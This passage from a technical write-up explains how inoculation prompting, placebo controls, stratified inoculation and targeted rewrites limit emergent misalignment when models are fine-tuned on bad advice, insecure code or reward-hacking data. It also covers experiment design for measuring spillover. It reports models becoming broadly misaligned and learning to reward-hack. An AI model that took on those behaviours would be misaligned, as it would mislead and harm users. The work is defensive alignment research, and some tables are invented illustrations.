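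His margin was 1.85 points for the main medical comparisons with the Qwen model, half the effect of rewriting a tenth of the bad answers. It was 4.5 points for most of the other comparisons, half the effect of rewriting a quarter. Even the smaller margin would be too wide for a single group with an expected effect of 1 point. With a margin of 1 point and an s of 1 point, TOST needs about 36 runs for an 80% chance of showing that a group's effect is equivalent to zero when the group has no effect.

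### Placebo prompts

Inoculation prompts need an additional control because any fixed prompt in the training data can change what the model learns. If every bad answer follows the same sentence, the model may learn to give such answers only after that sentence, regardless of what the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. It makes a prompt look effective when the model is tested without it, but it can also suppress traits that the developer wants to keep.

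A replication of seven experiments from earlier work on inoculation added prompts unrelated to the undesired trait, such as the fact that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the seven, at least some irrelevant prompts suppressed traits noticeably. One experiment was inconclusive. In the other, which taught a model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more widely. Most data points in these comparisons come from a single run, so the pattern across experiments is more reliable than any individual result.

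Even switching from one harmless system prompt to another between training and testing can affect how misaligned a model is in the test. Riché and Warncke used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." to test a model that had trained on insecure code with the Qwen models' default system prompt. It was much less misaligned than a model that had the helpful-assistant prompt in both training and testing.

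Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt gave no such protection, but they used a different model and different prompts. The size of the effect seems to depend strongly on these details, so a developer can't rely on a placebo test that someone else ran on a different setup.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model had no constant wording to pick up on. In a model trained to answer playfully in French and inoculated against playfulness, the rephrasings restored most of the French and made the answers only slightly more playful. But on bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking, they removed most or all of the protection against misalignment. The fixed wording may have provided much of that protection, or the variety may have made it harder for the model to connect the prompts with the bad behaviour. Riché and Warncke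 could not separate these explanations. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the undesired trait.

A prompt can also fail if it describes exactly what the training answers do, such as giving harmful medical advice. The model may already produce similar answers when it sees the prompt, so the loss starts low and the model learns little. Measuring the desired trait as well as the undesired one helps reveal this.

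*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (ICML 2026) tests whether inoculation still works on models whose pretraining data was curated to make them better aligned. It compares two such models with one trained on unfiltered data, all with 6.9 billion parameters, and uses both placebo prompts and equivalence tests. After fine-tuning, the three models had misalignment rates of 6.6% to 7.3% without inoculation and 0.2% to 0.3% with a strong inoculation prompt. Prompts that elicit the undesired trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. Conditionalization alone would not explain either result.

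In the equivalence test, inoculation reduced misalignment by the same amount in the curated and unfiltered models, to within 3 percentage points, at each of three prompt strengths. This test was easy to pass with the strong prompt. The misalignment rates started within a point of each other and all fell almost to zero, so the reductions could not have differed by more than about 0.8 points. The 3-point margin is also more than 40% of the original misalignment rate, so with weaker prompts the test could miss a difference that matters.

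The other treatments have placebos too:

| Treatment | Placebo for the same group | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | An irrelevant prompt of similar length | The meaning of the prompt |
| Rewrite | A paraphrase that keeps the bad advice | The corrected content |
| Removal | Removing as many random examples from the rest of the data | Which examples are missing |

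A placebo, such as an irrelevant prompt, is especially important when the developer wants to rank groups. Suppose an inoculation prompt lowers misalignment by 3 points in one group and 2 points in another, but an irrelevant prompt lowers it by 2.5 points in the first and has no effect in the second. The content of the inoculation prompt then accounts for only 0.5 points of the reduction in the first group, compared with 2 points in the second. The apparent benefit in the first group may disappear when users' prompts resemble those in the training data.

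Adding a placebo means the experiment needs more runs. If each group gets the inoculation prompt in a third of the runs, the placebo in another third and no prompt in the rest, the standard error of the difference between any two conditions is s√(6/R) instead of 2s/√R. Detecting a difference of 1 point then takes about 50 runs instead of 34.

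## Setting and testing the treatment rule

A treatment rule assigns treatments to examples based on each treatment's estimated benefit and cost, the developer's budget, and how likely each example is to be bad. The developer then has to test the rule as a whole, because a rule built from plausible estimates can still do no better than choosing examples at random.

### Benefit, cost and budget

With no limit on spending, the rule is to treat an example whenever the expected benefit is worth more than the resources the treatment uses. Comparing the two requires a common unit, so the developer must decide how much the outcome is worth in that unit. Suppose a company would spend 200 hours of expert time to lower its model's misalignment rate by 10 points, or 20 hours per point. Epifano's rewrites of randomly chosen bad answers lowered the rate by about 0.005 points each, which is worth about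 six minutes. That justifies having a language model rewrite the answers, as he did, but not a doctor, unless the doctor's corrections also improve the model's medical advice.

The most effective treatment can be a poor choice once costs count. Zhao and Harinen (2019), in *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization*, give an example from a promotion campaign for a new product. They define the net value of a user as

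(v − s) · Y − c

where Y is 1 if the user converts (starts using the product) and 0 otherwise, v is the value of a conversion, s is a cost that arises only if the user converts, such as a discount, and c is the cost of contacting the user. In their rescaled units, v is 1, c is 0.01, and s is 0.2 for one promotion and 0.3 for the other.

| | Share of users who convert | Net value per 1,000 users |
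|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 0.53% | 5.3 |
| Smaller promotion | 1.39% | 1.1 |
| Larger promotion | 2.18% | 5.3 |

The larger promotion quadrupled the conversion rate but earned no more than doing nothing. Net value rose when models fitted to net value chose each user's promotion, but not when models chose by predicted conversion. Most of the cost of contacting users was hidden, because users who get too many emails unsubscribe. The hidden harm of a safety treatment is usually damage to the desired trait.

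With a fixed budget, the developer should rank examples by benefit per unit of cost. Here is an invented case with 60 hours of expert time:

| Group of bad answers | Benefit of rewriting it | Hours needed | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 3.0 points | 60 | 0.05 |
| Minor injuries | 2.0 points | 20 | 0.10 |
| Diet | 1.2 points | 15 | 0.08 |

Ranking by benefit alone would put all 60 hours into drug interactions and gain 3 points. Ranking by benefit per hour would cover minor injuries and diet and leave 25 hours for some of the drug interactions, gaining about 4.5 points if the benefits are additive. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) tests this principle on health data in which costs vary between people and are unknown in advance. With a budget of one prescription or one outpatient visit per person, rules that considered both benefit and cost clearly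 did better than random choice, while a rule that ignored costs produced no statistically significant gain.

Having several treatments complicates the ranking. Suppose an inoculation prompt takes an hour and lowers the misalignment rate by 1 point, while rewriting the same group takes 21 hours and lowers it by 1.5 points. Rewriting should then be judged on the extra half point it gains for 20 extra hours. A developer on a small budget would use prompts everywhere, then switch some groups to rewriting as the budget grew. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which a larger budget shifts spending towards treatments that have a larger effect but give less per unit of cost.

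A developer with a fixed budget only needs to rank the examples correctly by benefit, without knowing how large each benefit is. *Rank-Learner*, a method presented in 2026, learns this ranking directly, on the grounds that estimating every effect precisely is harder than the decision requires. A developer who still has to set the budget also needs to know how large the benefits are.

### A threshold for uncertain labels

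An inoculation prompt costs almost nothing to add. Its main cost is the harm it may do to a clean example, and the developer often doesn't know for certain which examples are clean. Let p be the probability that an example is mixed, C the loss from treating a clean example, and L the loss from missing a mixed one. Treating the example has an expected loss of (1 − p)C, and leaving it alone has an expected loss of pL. The developer should therefore treat it when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

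p > C / (C + L)

If L is ten times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so an example that is 85% likely to be clean should still get the prompt. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A judge's score of 9 out of 100 may not mean a 9% chance that the example is mixed, so the developer should label a few hundred examples by hand and check what fraction are mixed at each score.

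A classifier that is good enough for a mostly clean dataset can be far too lenient for a mostly mixed one. Suppose 950 of 1,000 examples are mixed, and a classifier passes 90% of the clean examples and 1% of the mixed ones as clean. It passes 45 clean examples and about 10 mixed ones, so roughly 17% of the examples it passes are mixed. If only half of the 1,000 examples were mixed, the same classifier would pass 450 clean examples and 5 mixed ones, and about 1% would be mixed.

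### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues developed a treatment rule for datasets that are mostly mixed, and call it stratified inoculation prompting. They tested it on six combinations of model and traits, with a clean and a mixed answer to each of about 5,000 requests. For each training run, they did the following:

1. They took clean answers for a random 5% of the dataset, about 250 examples.
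2. They repeated each clean example about five times, so that clean examples filled 25% of the training positions. Mixed examples filled the rest, which kept the amount of training fixed.
3. They put the same inoculation prompt before every mixed example. For financial advice it was "You give reckless financial advice."
4. They gave the clean examples a variety of prompts that do not ask for the undesired trait. These were ordinary assistant prompts, irrelevant facts such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods", requests for the opposite behaviour, and an order to disobey the inoculation prompt.

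They compared this with uniform inoculation, in which every example gets the inoculation prompt and the 250 clean examples appear once. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over three seeds. The leakage score is the average strength of the undesired trait under six kinds of prompt that don't request it, some worded much like the inoculation prompt. Each cell below shows the uniform inoculation score before the arrow and the stratified inoculation score after it.

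| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait | Desired trait score | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | Introducing itself | Flattery | 93.6 → 95.4 | 50.7 → 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | French | Capital letters | 52.9 → 71.2 | 31.1 → 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 67.9 → 81.0 | 21.0 → 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 76.7 → 83.0 | 62.5 → 31.6 |
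| OLMo 2 (32B) | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 87.9 → 80.1 | 79.1 → 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Advice for different cases | Dangerous medical advice | 82.9 → 90.2 | 72.9 → 29.7 |

Leakage fell in all six setups. The desired trait became stronger in five, although the gain was statistically clear in only three. In the sixth, financial advice, the model used fewer technical terms than with uniform inoculation. This setup also had the most leakage left to remove. Stratified inoculation scored 28.6, compared with 3.9 for a model trained entirely on clean financial answers.

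In the three setups with harmful advice, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured emergent misalignment.

| Training | Financial | Sports | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Mixed data, no inoculation | 76.0% | 33.9% | 59.9% |
| Uniform inoculation | 28.5% | 11.0% | 29.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 12.6% | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| Clean answers only | 17.4% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Stratified inoculation did about as well here as training only on clean answers. Some caution is needed with the financial figures because they count only coherent answers, and just over a third of the stratified model's answers qualified.

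### What each part of the method contributes

The method changes the prompts on the clean examples, varies those prompts, and repeats the examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested intermediate versions, so we can add the changes one at a time. The figures are simple averages of their scores over the six setups.

| Treatment of the clean examples | Desired trait | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt, no repetition | 77 | 53 |
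| One ordinary assistant prompt, no repetition | 82 | 43 |
| Varied prompts, no repetition | 81 | 35 |
| Varied prompts, repeated to 25% of positions | 83 | 22 |

Removing the inoculation prompt from the clean examples produced most of the gain in the desired trait and cut leakage by 10 points. Variety cut leakage by another 8 points and repetition by another 12. These contributions depend on the order in which the changes are added. Repetition also helped somewhat when every example kept the inoculation prompt, but stratified inoculation still did better.

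The averages combine setups with very different results. For capital letters, a single ordinary prompt lowered leakage only from 31 to 29, while varied prompts lowered it to 10. Variety made no clear difference for medical advice. For poetic style, one ordinary prompt raised leakage from 20 to 30. Varied prompts lowered it to 24, and it fell below the level for uniform inoculation only with repetition. Leaving out either kind of prompt that opposes the undesired trait raised average leakage by 1.5 to 2 points, while leaving out the ordinary prompts or the irrelevant facts had no clear effect.

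Repeating clean examples reduces leakage most when they are scarce. Leakage is measured on a scale where 100 is the level after training on mixed data without inoculation. With 50 clean examples (1% of the dataset), repeating them until they filled half of the training positions lowered leakage by 25 points. With 250, it lowered leakage by 13 points, although going from a 25% clean share to 50% raised leakage slightly, mainly because of a marked rise for financial advice. At a 25% share, 250 repeated examples produced slightly less leakage than 1,250 different ones, so a developer short of clean data loses little by repeating it.

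The clean examples also have to show the desired trait. In a variant of the French setup, 90% of the training examples had the inoculation prompt and answers in French and in capitals. The other 10% had ordinary prompts. When the answers to those ordinary prompts were in French without capitals, the trained model scored 69 for French under an ordinary prompt. When they were in English, it scored 2, the same as before training. The model had seen thousands of French answers, but apparently learned to give them only when given the inoculation prompt. French answers to school maths problems worked nearly as well as French answers to requests like those in the rest of the data, so the clean examples don't need to match that data closely.

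### Why keep the mixed examples?

A developer with 250 reliable clean examples could drop the mixed ones and train on the clean ones alone, about twenty times each. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this as a control. It leaked less than stratified inoculation on average and kept only slightly less of the desired trait. For medical advice it did better on both measures, with a desired trait score of 90.8 and a leakage score of 17.1, compared with 90.2 and 29.7 for stratified inoculation.

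Removal with repetition failed in two setups. In one, the model gave much less historical context, scoring 66 instead of 83. In the other, on financial advice, 287 of 600 answers were too garbled to score, probably because the model had overfitted to a few examples. Most of the desired traits in these experiments are simple habits that a model can learn from 250 examples. Mixed data is worth keeping when a task takes more examples to learn than the clean group contains, so removal with repetition should be a baseline for any stratified rule.

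### The cost of labelling errors

In these experiments, the researchers knew which examples were clean because they had created them, but a developer has to rely on a classifier. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of classifier mistakes by swapping answers at random in the finished dataset and training again.

| Share of the affected group with the wrong answer | Leakage with mixed answers in the clean group | Leakage with clean answers in the inoculated group | Leakage with both errors |
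|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

A 5% error in the clean group, about a dozen bad examples each repeated five times, raised leakage by 7 points. Leakage fell slightly with a 50% error in the inoculated group, which gave almost 1,900 clean answers an unnecessary prompt. With half of the clean group mixed, the model leaked more than under uniform inoculation, which had a leakage score of 53. A straight line between the measured points suggests that the two approaches would leak equally at an error of about 40% in the clean group.

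The effects of these errors differ between setups. When half of the clean group was mixed, leakage rose by 46 points for financial advice but by only 25 for sports advice. Unnecessary inoculation clearly lowered leakage for poetic style, sports advice and medical advice, by up to 9 points, and had no clear effect in the other three setups. For flattery, contrary to the usual pattern, both errors together caused somewhat more leakage than mixed answers in the clean group alone.

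In an earlier version of their work, which covered five setups, Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend treating an example as clean only if the classifier is confident that it is, and inoculating every uncertain example. They also suggest discarding examples that show only the undesired trait, since the model learns nothing useful from them.

If leakage is the only measure, treating a clean example does no harm, so C and the threshold would both be zero. A developer who followed that rule would inoculate every example, which is uniform inoculation. The experiment doesn't capture the harm of treating clean examples because the clean group always had 250 members. In practice, a stricter threshold shrinks the group, and losing a clean example matters more when few are left. C therefore depends on how the other examples are assigned, as effects in fine-tuning usually do. Since even 50 repeated examples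 help a great deal, the developer can use a strict threshold until the group is quite small.

The classifier described above, whose clean group is 17% mixed, would add between 7 and 21 points of leakage. Reading 250 examples by hand takes a day or two and may be the better choice. Random errors are also less harmful than real ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that a real classifier may miss subtle cases or misjudge a whole subject area, but they did not test one.

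### When half of the data is bad

A mostly mixed dataset is an extreme case. One researcher posted a smaller experiment online in 2026 in which half of the examples were bad, meaning they showed evil intent, made-up facts or flattery. Every example also showed a desired trait, either citing sources or writing in capital letters (unlike in the French setup, where capital letters were not the desired trait). The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the inoculation prompt on every example, and then with that prompt on only the bad examples and the model's default prompt on the rest.

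Both versions suppressed the undesired trait about equally. Selective inoculation preserved more of the capital letters than the other version did, but almost no more of the source citing. The researcher suspects that the benefit depends on how closely the model's representations of the two traits overlap. Models trained to cite sources also kept making up facts at a high rate, possibly because the language model that had inserted the citations invented some of them. Each condition had a single run and each trait only 20 test questions, so small differences are unreliable. The result for capital letters agrees with the larger study.

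The same researcher also tried to inoculate against traits that nobody had identified in advance. The method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. It had four steps:

1. Run the training answers and the model's own answers through the original model, and find the 200 features that are most active in the training answers by comparison.
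2. Have a language model describe each feature and discard those that the desired trait or ordinary assistant behaviour would explain.
3. Have it write an inoculation prompt based on the remaining features.
4. Add the prompt to an example if at least three of its ten most unusual features are among those remaining.

The treatment usually suppressed the trait in the data but did little against the other harmful traits that training caused, such as flattery in a model trained on made-up facts. The researcher chose the cut-off of three features without testing others. Published results for a simpler method, in which a language model flags suspicious examples and writes the prompt, cover only one of the six datasets.

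### Inoculating data that is already clean

A developer needs to sort the examples only if unnecessary inoculation can do harm. Wichers and colleagues applied inoculation prompts to entirely clean datasets and found no significant loss of task performance. In the coding data, the prompt told the model to write code that works only on the visible test, but the answers were correct, general code. On a standard test of following instructions, the coding model did as well as one trained without the prompt, but a model trained with an inoculation prompt on clean Reddit replies did worse.

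In an online discussion, readers asked how training a model to ignore its instructions could do so little damage. A member of the team replied that the model learns to ignore only one sentence of the prompt and still follows the rest, which describes the task. That would explain why the model kept its coding ability, but not the result on Reddit replies.

Another commenter warned that good answers after a bad instruction teach the model to disregard the instruction, which then can no longer account for the bad answers elsewhere in the data. This may be why a general prompt about malice had little effect when only half of the code in Tan and colleagues' dataset was insecure. In the experiments on labelling errors, however, leakage did not rise even when half of the inoculated answers were clean. Those models were also trained on clean examples with ordinary prompts, which may have kept leakage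 from rising.

One proposal from the discussion resembles stratified inoculation. A developer would check about 100 examples thoroughly and give them a harmless prompt, then give the other 10,000 a prompt that permits cheating. Somebody also suggested a single prompt that is true of all the data, such as an instruction to use an unintended shortcut only where one exists. The team had found that such general instructions work less well than specific ones, perhaps because current models can't tell in advance which shortcuts the training data contains.

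### Uplift curves and the Qini measure

An *uplift curve* shows how well a ranking works at every budget, whereas the comparisons so far have been between complete rules at one setting. Suppose an insurer has four equally large groups of customers, and a call changes their renewal rates by +4, +2, +1 and −1 percentage points. The insurer ranks the groups correctly and calls them in that order.

| Share of customers called | Average effect on those called | Rise in the overall renewal rate | Rise if chosen at random |
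|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 points | 1.00 points | 0.38 points |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 1.50 points | 0.75 points |
| 75% | 2.3 points | 1.75 points | 1.13 points |
| 100% | 1.5 points | 1.50 points | 1.50 points |

The third column gives the values of the curve. The curve rises steeply at first, then falls at the end because the last group consists of do-not-disturbs. Choosing at random gives a straight line to the same end point. The *Qini coefficient* is the area between the curve and this line, here 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. It is zero for a ranking no better than chance and negative for a worse one.

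Analysts estimate the curve from an experiment. Zhao and Harinen sort the customers in a test set into 100 bins by predicted uplift and calculate the difference between treated and untreated customers in the top bins. When there are several treatments, they use only the untreated customers and those who happened to get the treatment the model recommends for them. The curve then ends at the effect of giving everyone their recommended treatment, so two models' curves can end at different heights.

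Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, put the Qini coefficient into a wider family of measures. They start from the advantage of treating the top share q:

A(q) = average effect in the top share q − average effect in the whole population

The *rank-weighted average treatment effect* is a weighted sum of this advantage over all budgets:

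RATE = ∫₀¹ w(q) A(q) dq

With w(q) = q, this is the Qini coefficient. With w(q) = 1, small budgets count for more, which suits a developer who can treat only a few examples. The measure doesn't depend on how a ranking was produced, so it can compare an uplift model with a harm score or a rule of thumb. Yadlowsky and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for it.

Those intervals assume many units with separate outcomes, which a misalignment rate does not provide. The developer has to measure each point on the curve by treating the top examples, retraining with several seeds, and doing the same for an equally large random selection. The developer can then estimate the uncertainty from the variation between runs.

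### Rewrites chosen by a judge or by attribution

Epifano's experiments on bad medical advice give several points on such a curve. The table shows the misalignment rate after he rewrote the chosen answers.

| Number of answers rewritten | Random bad answers | Chosen by a judge | Chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 685 (10% of the number of bad answers) | 24.8% | 22.3% | 25.1% |
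| 1,712 (25%) | 19.5% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| 3,425 (50%) | 14.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Using the judge to choose which answers to rewrite saves substantial work compared with choosing at random. A developer choosing at random would have to rewrite about 1,170 answers to match the effect of rewriting the judge's 685, and about 2,800 to match its 1,712, based on linear interpolation between the points on the random curve. The advantage disappears once the developer rewrites every answer, because both methods then choose the same ones.

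Attribution, which ranked examples by estimated influence, did 2.8 points worse than the judge (95% interval 0.7 to 4.9), partly because it picked many harmless examples and the judge picked only one. The random bad answers had a built-in advantage because Epifano drew them using the dataset's own labels. Attribution beat random examples from the whole dataset by only 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. A fairer use of attribution might be to rank only the answers that a judge has already flagged.

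The judge was also much cheaper, at a few dollars. Scoring every example with the attribution methods took nearly 12 hours on an H100 processor, and checking the ranking took 20 more training runs. A judge is therefore the sensible default for choosing rewrites, as Epifano concludes.

But the judge's advantage was smaller with the Gemma model, and it disappeared on financial advice, where rewriting a random quarter of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate by 18.9 points. The financial answers may be so uniformly reckless that it hardly matters which ones a developer corrects. Testing random selection first would help show whether a ranking is needed.

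### Testing the rule on new runs and new questions

A developer who tries several rules and keeps the best one will overestimate how good it is. Suppose ten rules are equally effective, the developer tests each with three runs, and runs differ by a standard deviation of 1 point. Each rule's average then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the best of the ten will look, on average, about 0.9 points better than it is, by luck. The same happens when the developer picks the budget at the peak of a single curve. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* gives confidence intervals for each point on a Qini curve separately, but according to the paper, choosing a budget from the curve requires intervals that hold for all points at once.

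Epifano's attribution ranking predicted the results of retraining well on the groups he used to choose it, but not on new groups. Also, of the 71 misaligned answers on which he based the influence scores, 67 were to the same question about gender roles. We might learn little about misalignment in general even from a perfect ranking for that question.

The developer should fix the whole rule, including its threshold and budget, and then test it on runs and questions not used to choose it. If the rule will be used on future data, the test should also include examples that arrived after the rule was fixed. Suitable comparisons are treating no examples, treating all of them, and treating the same number as the rule does, chosen at random. The test should also measure the desired trait, because stratified inoculation on financial advice looked like a clear success until the desired trait, use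 of technical terms, was measured.

Testing a finished rule takes fewer runs than estimating the quantities it depends on. Given the run-to-run variation in Epifano's data, about 17 runs of each rule would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1 point, and about five of each would usually be enough for 2 points. Smaller differences may not be worth the effort.

The treatment rule needs to be tested again on each new model, since models agree only partly on which examples are the most influential. In the experiment with half-bad data, the researcher reused Qwen's feature-based labels and prompts to train Llama and Gemma models. The labels and prompts still suppressed the trait in the training data but failed to suppress the other traits. A judge's scores stay the same when the model changes, but the benefit of following them may not, as the smaller gain with Gemma suggests. A developer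 can start with the old ranking and compare it with random selection on the new model. If the ranking no longer does better, the developer has to recalculate the influence scores and the benefit estimates.

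## Measuring spillover

Treating some examples can change what the model learns from the rest, or how it behaves on unrelated prompts. These side effects are called *spillover*. Some are harmful, but others are helpful, as when correcting answers about nosebleeds also improves the model's advice on sprained ankles. A developer cannot find spillover by comparing treated and untreated examples in one run, because it has already affected the untreated ones.

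### Four effects of one treatment

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with vaccines, which protect some people who never receive them. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) divided the population into groups, such as villages, and assumed that vaccinating one person can affect others in the same group but nobody outside it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption *partial interference*.

In groups where a share α receives the treatment, let Ȳ(1, α) be the average outcome for treated people, Ȳ(0, α) the average for untreated people, and Ȳ(α) the average for everyone. Ȳ(0, 0) is the average where nobody receives the treatment. In *Causal Inference and Networks*, Buchanan expresses Hudgens and Halloran's four effects as differences between such averages. The comparison here is always with groups that receive no treatment, but any two shares could be compared.

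| Effect | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(1, α) − Ȳ(0, α) | Treated and untreated people in the same kind of group |
| Indirect | Ȳ(0, α) − Ȳ(0, 0) | Untreated people in treated groups and people in untreated groups |
| Total | Ȳ(1, α) − Ȳ(0, 0) | Treated people and people in untreated groups |
| Overall | Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(0, 0) | Everybody in treated groups and people in untreated groups |

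The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because Ȳ(0, α) cancels. Without interference, the indirect effect is zero, so the direct and total effects are equal. All four can change with α, so a report of any of them should state the share treated.

### Two-stage designs

An experiment that treats half of every group cannot measure the indirect effect, because it has no groups with different treated shares to compare. A two-stage design solves this by randomly choosing what share of each group to treat, then which members to treat.

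Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to evaluate a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose which job seekers to offer help at random within each market.

After eight months, unemployed young people in the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But Crépon and colleagues found that these gains did not last and came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit.

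For example, suppose 100 people compete for 30 jobs and a programme helps 50 of them. If 20 people in the programme and 10 outside it find jobs, the programme seems to double a person's chances. The direct effect is +20 percentage points, but the overall effect is zero because 30 people would have found jobs without the programme.

The share treated is only one way to summarise everyone else's treatment. Aronow and Samii, in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013), set out a more general framework based on *exposure mappings*, which reduce the full assignment to one of a few conditions for each unit. In a social network, a person's condition could depend on whether they get the treatment and whether at least one friend does. Each person then has four potential outcomes instead of one for every possible assignment.

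People differ in how likely they are to end up in each condition. If a coin flip decides each treatment, a person with one friend has a 50% chance of having at least one treated friend, while a person with three friends has an 87.5% chance. The analyst corrects for this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be in their condition. For training data, a sensible mapping might define each example's condition by its own treatment and the share of similar examples the developer treated, since correcting advice on drug interactions may affect other medical advice more than advice on car repairs.

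### A two-stage design for training runs

A training run corresponds to one of the French labour markets. All the examples in a run share one model, so the share of examples treated has to vary between runs. Partial interference is more plausible here than in France because separate runs do not affect each other, while a job seeker can look for work in the next city.

A practical plan would be as follows:

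1. Divide the bad examples into clusters, such as 20 topics of about equal size. Write new prompts that resemble the examples in each cluster, plus a set of prompts that resembles none of them.
2. Divide the runs equally between treated shares of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%.
3. In each run, choose the treated clusters at random. With 20 clusters, that means none, five, ten or fifteen.
4. Train every model with the same number of updates.
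5. Test every model on all the prompts. Average the results separately for prompts that resemble treated examples, untreated examples and neither.

Each run needs a fresh random choice of clusters. The prompts for a given topic then count as treated in some runs and untreated in others, so it doesn't matter much if some topics are harder than others.

The table gives invented results for rewriting bad advice. Each figure is the share of answers that contain bad advice, averaged over runs.

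| Share of clusters treated | Prompts like treated examples | Prompts like untreated examples | Prompts like neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 20% |
| 25% | 18% | 32% | 17% |
| 50% | 14% | 36% | 13% |
| 75% | 10% | 42% | 9% |

Subtraction gives the effects in percentage points. The overall effect uses the average at a share of 50%, which is 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 36% = 25%.

| Effect | 25% treated | 50% treated | 75% treated |
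|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 18 − 32 = −14 | 14 − 36 = −22 | 10 − 42 = −32 |
| Indirect | 32 − 30 = +2 | 36 − 30 = +6 | 42 − 30 = +12 |
| Total | 18 − 30 = −12 | 14 − 30 = −16 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Overall | 28.5 − 30 = −1.5 | 25 − 30 = −5 | 18 − 30 = −12 |
| Change on prompts like neither | 17 − 20 = −3 | 13 − 20 = −7 | 9 − 20 = −11 |

A developer who trained one model with half of the clusters treated would see 14% for treated topics and 36% for untreated ones, and might report an improvement of 22 points, but the real improvement across all topics is 5 points. A standard safety test would not reveal the problem, because the rate also fell on prompts that resemble neither group. Only a comparison with the untreated runs shows that advice on the untreated topics got worse.

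The overall effect weights topics by how often they appear in the training data, which may differ from how often users ask about them. If 80% of users' questions concerned the untreated topics, the average rate at a share of 50% would be 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 36 = 31.6%. The treatment would then have made the model slightly worse for its users.

If the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, five runs at each share are usually enough to detect a difference of 2 points, for a total of 20 runs. The random choice of clusters adds some variation, so a careful developer would plan for more runs. Testing only two shares, zero and the one the developer intends to use, requires fewer runs.

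The design measures spillover when the treated clusters are chosen at random. The developer's actual rule may choose clusters that are unusually similar to one another or unusually harmful, so measuring its spillover requires a few separate runs with the same three sets of prompts. A single run can estimate only the direct effect, and only if training is as stable as Even and colleagues require.

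### Effects on what untreated examples teach

Tan and colleagues give the clearest example of treated data changing the effect of untreated data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, then tested it on general chat prompts. Without treatment, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

They then put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half and left the French half unchanged. The new model reliably answered in French and never in Spanish. When they inoculated the French half instead, the model reliably answered in Spanish. A smaller Qwen model gave similar results.

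The French examples were identical in both datasets, but they had a much larger effect when the Spanish ones had a prompt. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because an answer in French cannot also be in Spanish. But the model could have gone back to English, as it did when Tan and colleagues inoculated against Spanish in data that had no French. The French examples apparently had more influence once they no longer competed with the Spanish ones.

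This would be a problem for a developer who treats one kind of bad answer and leaves another untreated. Suppose half of the answers in a dataset flatter the user and the other half give reckless advice. Inoculating only against flattery might make the model more reckless than if it had not been inoculated at all.

It is less clear that the meaning of the prompt caused the shift. The French examples also looked more like the test prompts, since neither had the added instruction. An irrelevant sentence before the Spanish examples might have had much the same effect, and a placebo run would show whether it does. A developer can measure this kind of spillover by varying the share of treated examples and tracking the trait that the untreated examples teach, both on prompts like those examples and on general ones.

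### Effects on the desired trait

A fixed inoculation prompt often suppresses more than the trait it describes. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke taught a model to write in French and in capital letters, and in another experiment to be poetic and sceptical. They wanted to keep only the French and the poetic style. When they trained with one fixed inoculation prompt and tested the model on questions with no added prompt, the desired traits almost disappeared along with the undesired ones.

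As with the playful French answers, rephrasing the prompt brought the desired traits back, and here the undesired ones stayed suppressed.

In these experiments on pairs of styles, they also found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew, so a pilot on a small sample may understate the damage. Their experiments on Spanish and capital letters showed no clear trend with dataset size.

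Inoculation can also strengthen a desired trait. Riché and Warncke added source citations to bad medical advice and inoculated against misalignment. The model cited sources more often than it did without inoculation, possibly because misalignment had been interfering with citation.

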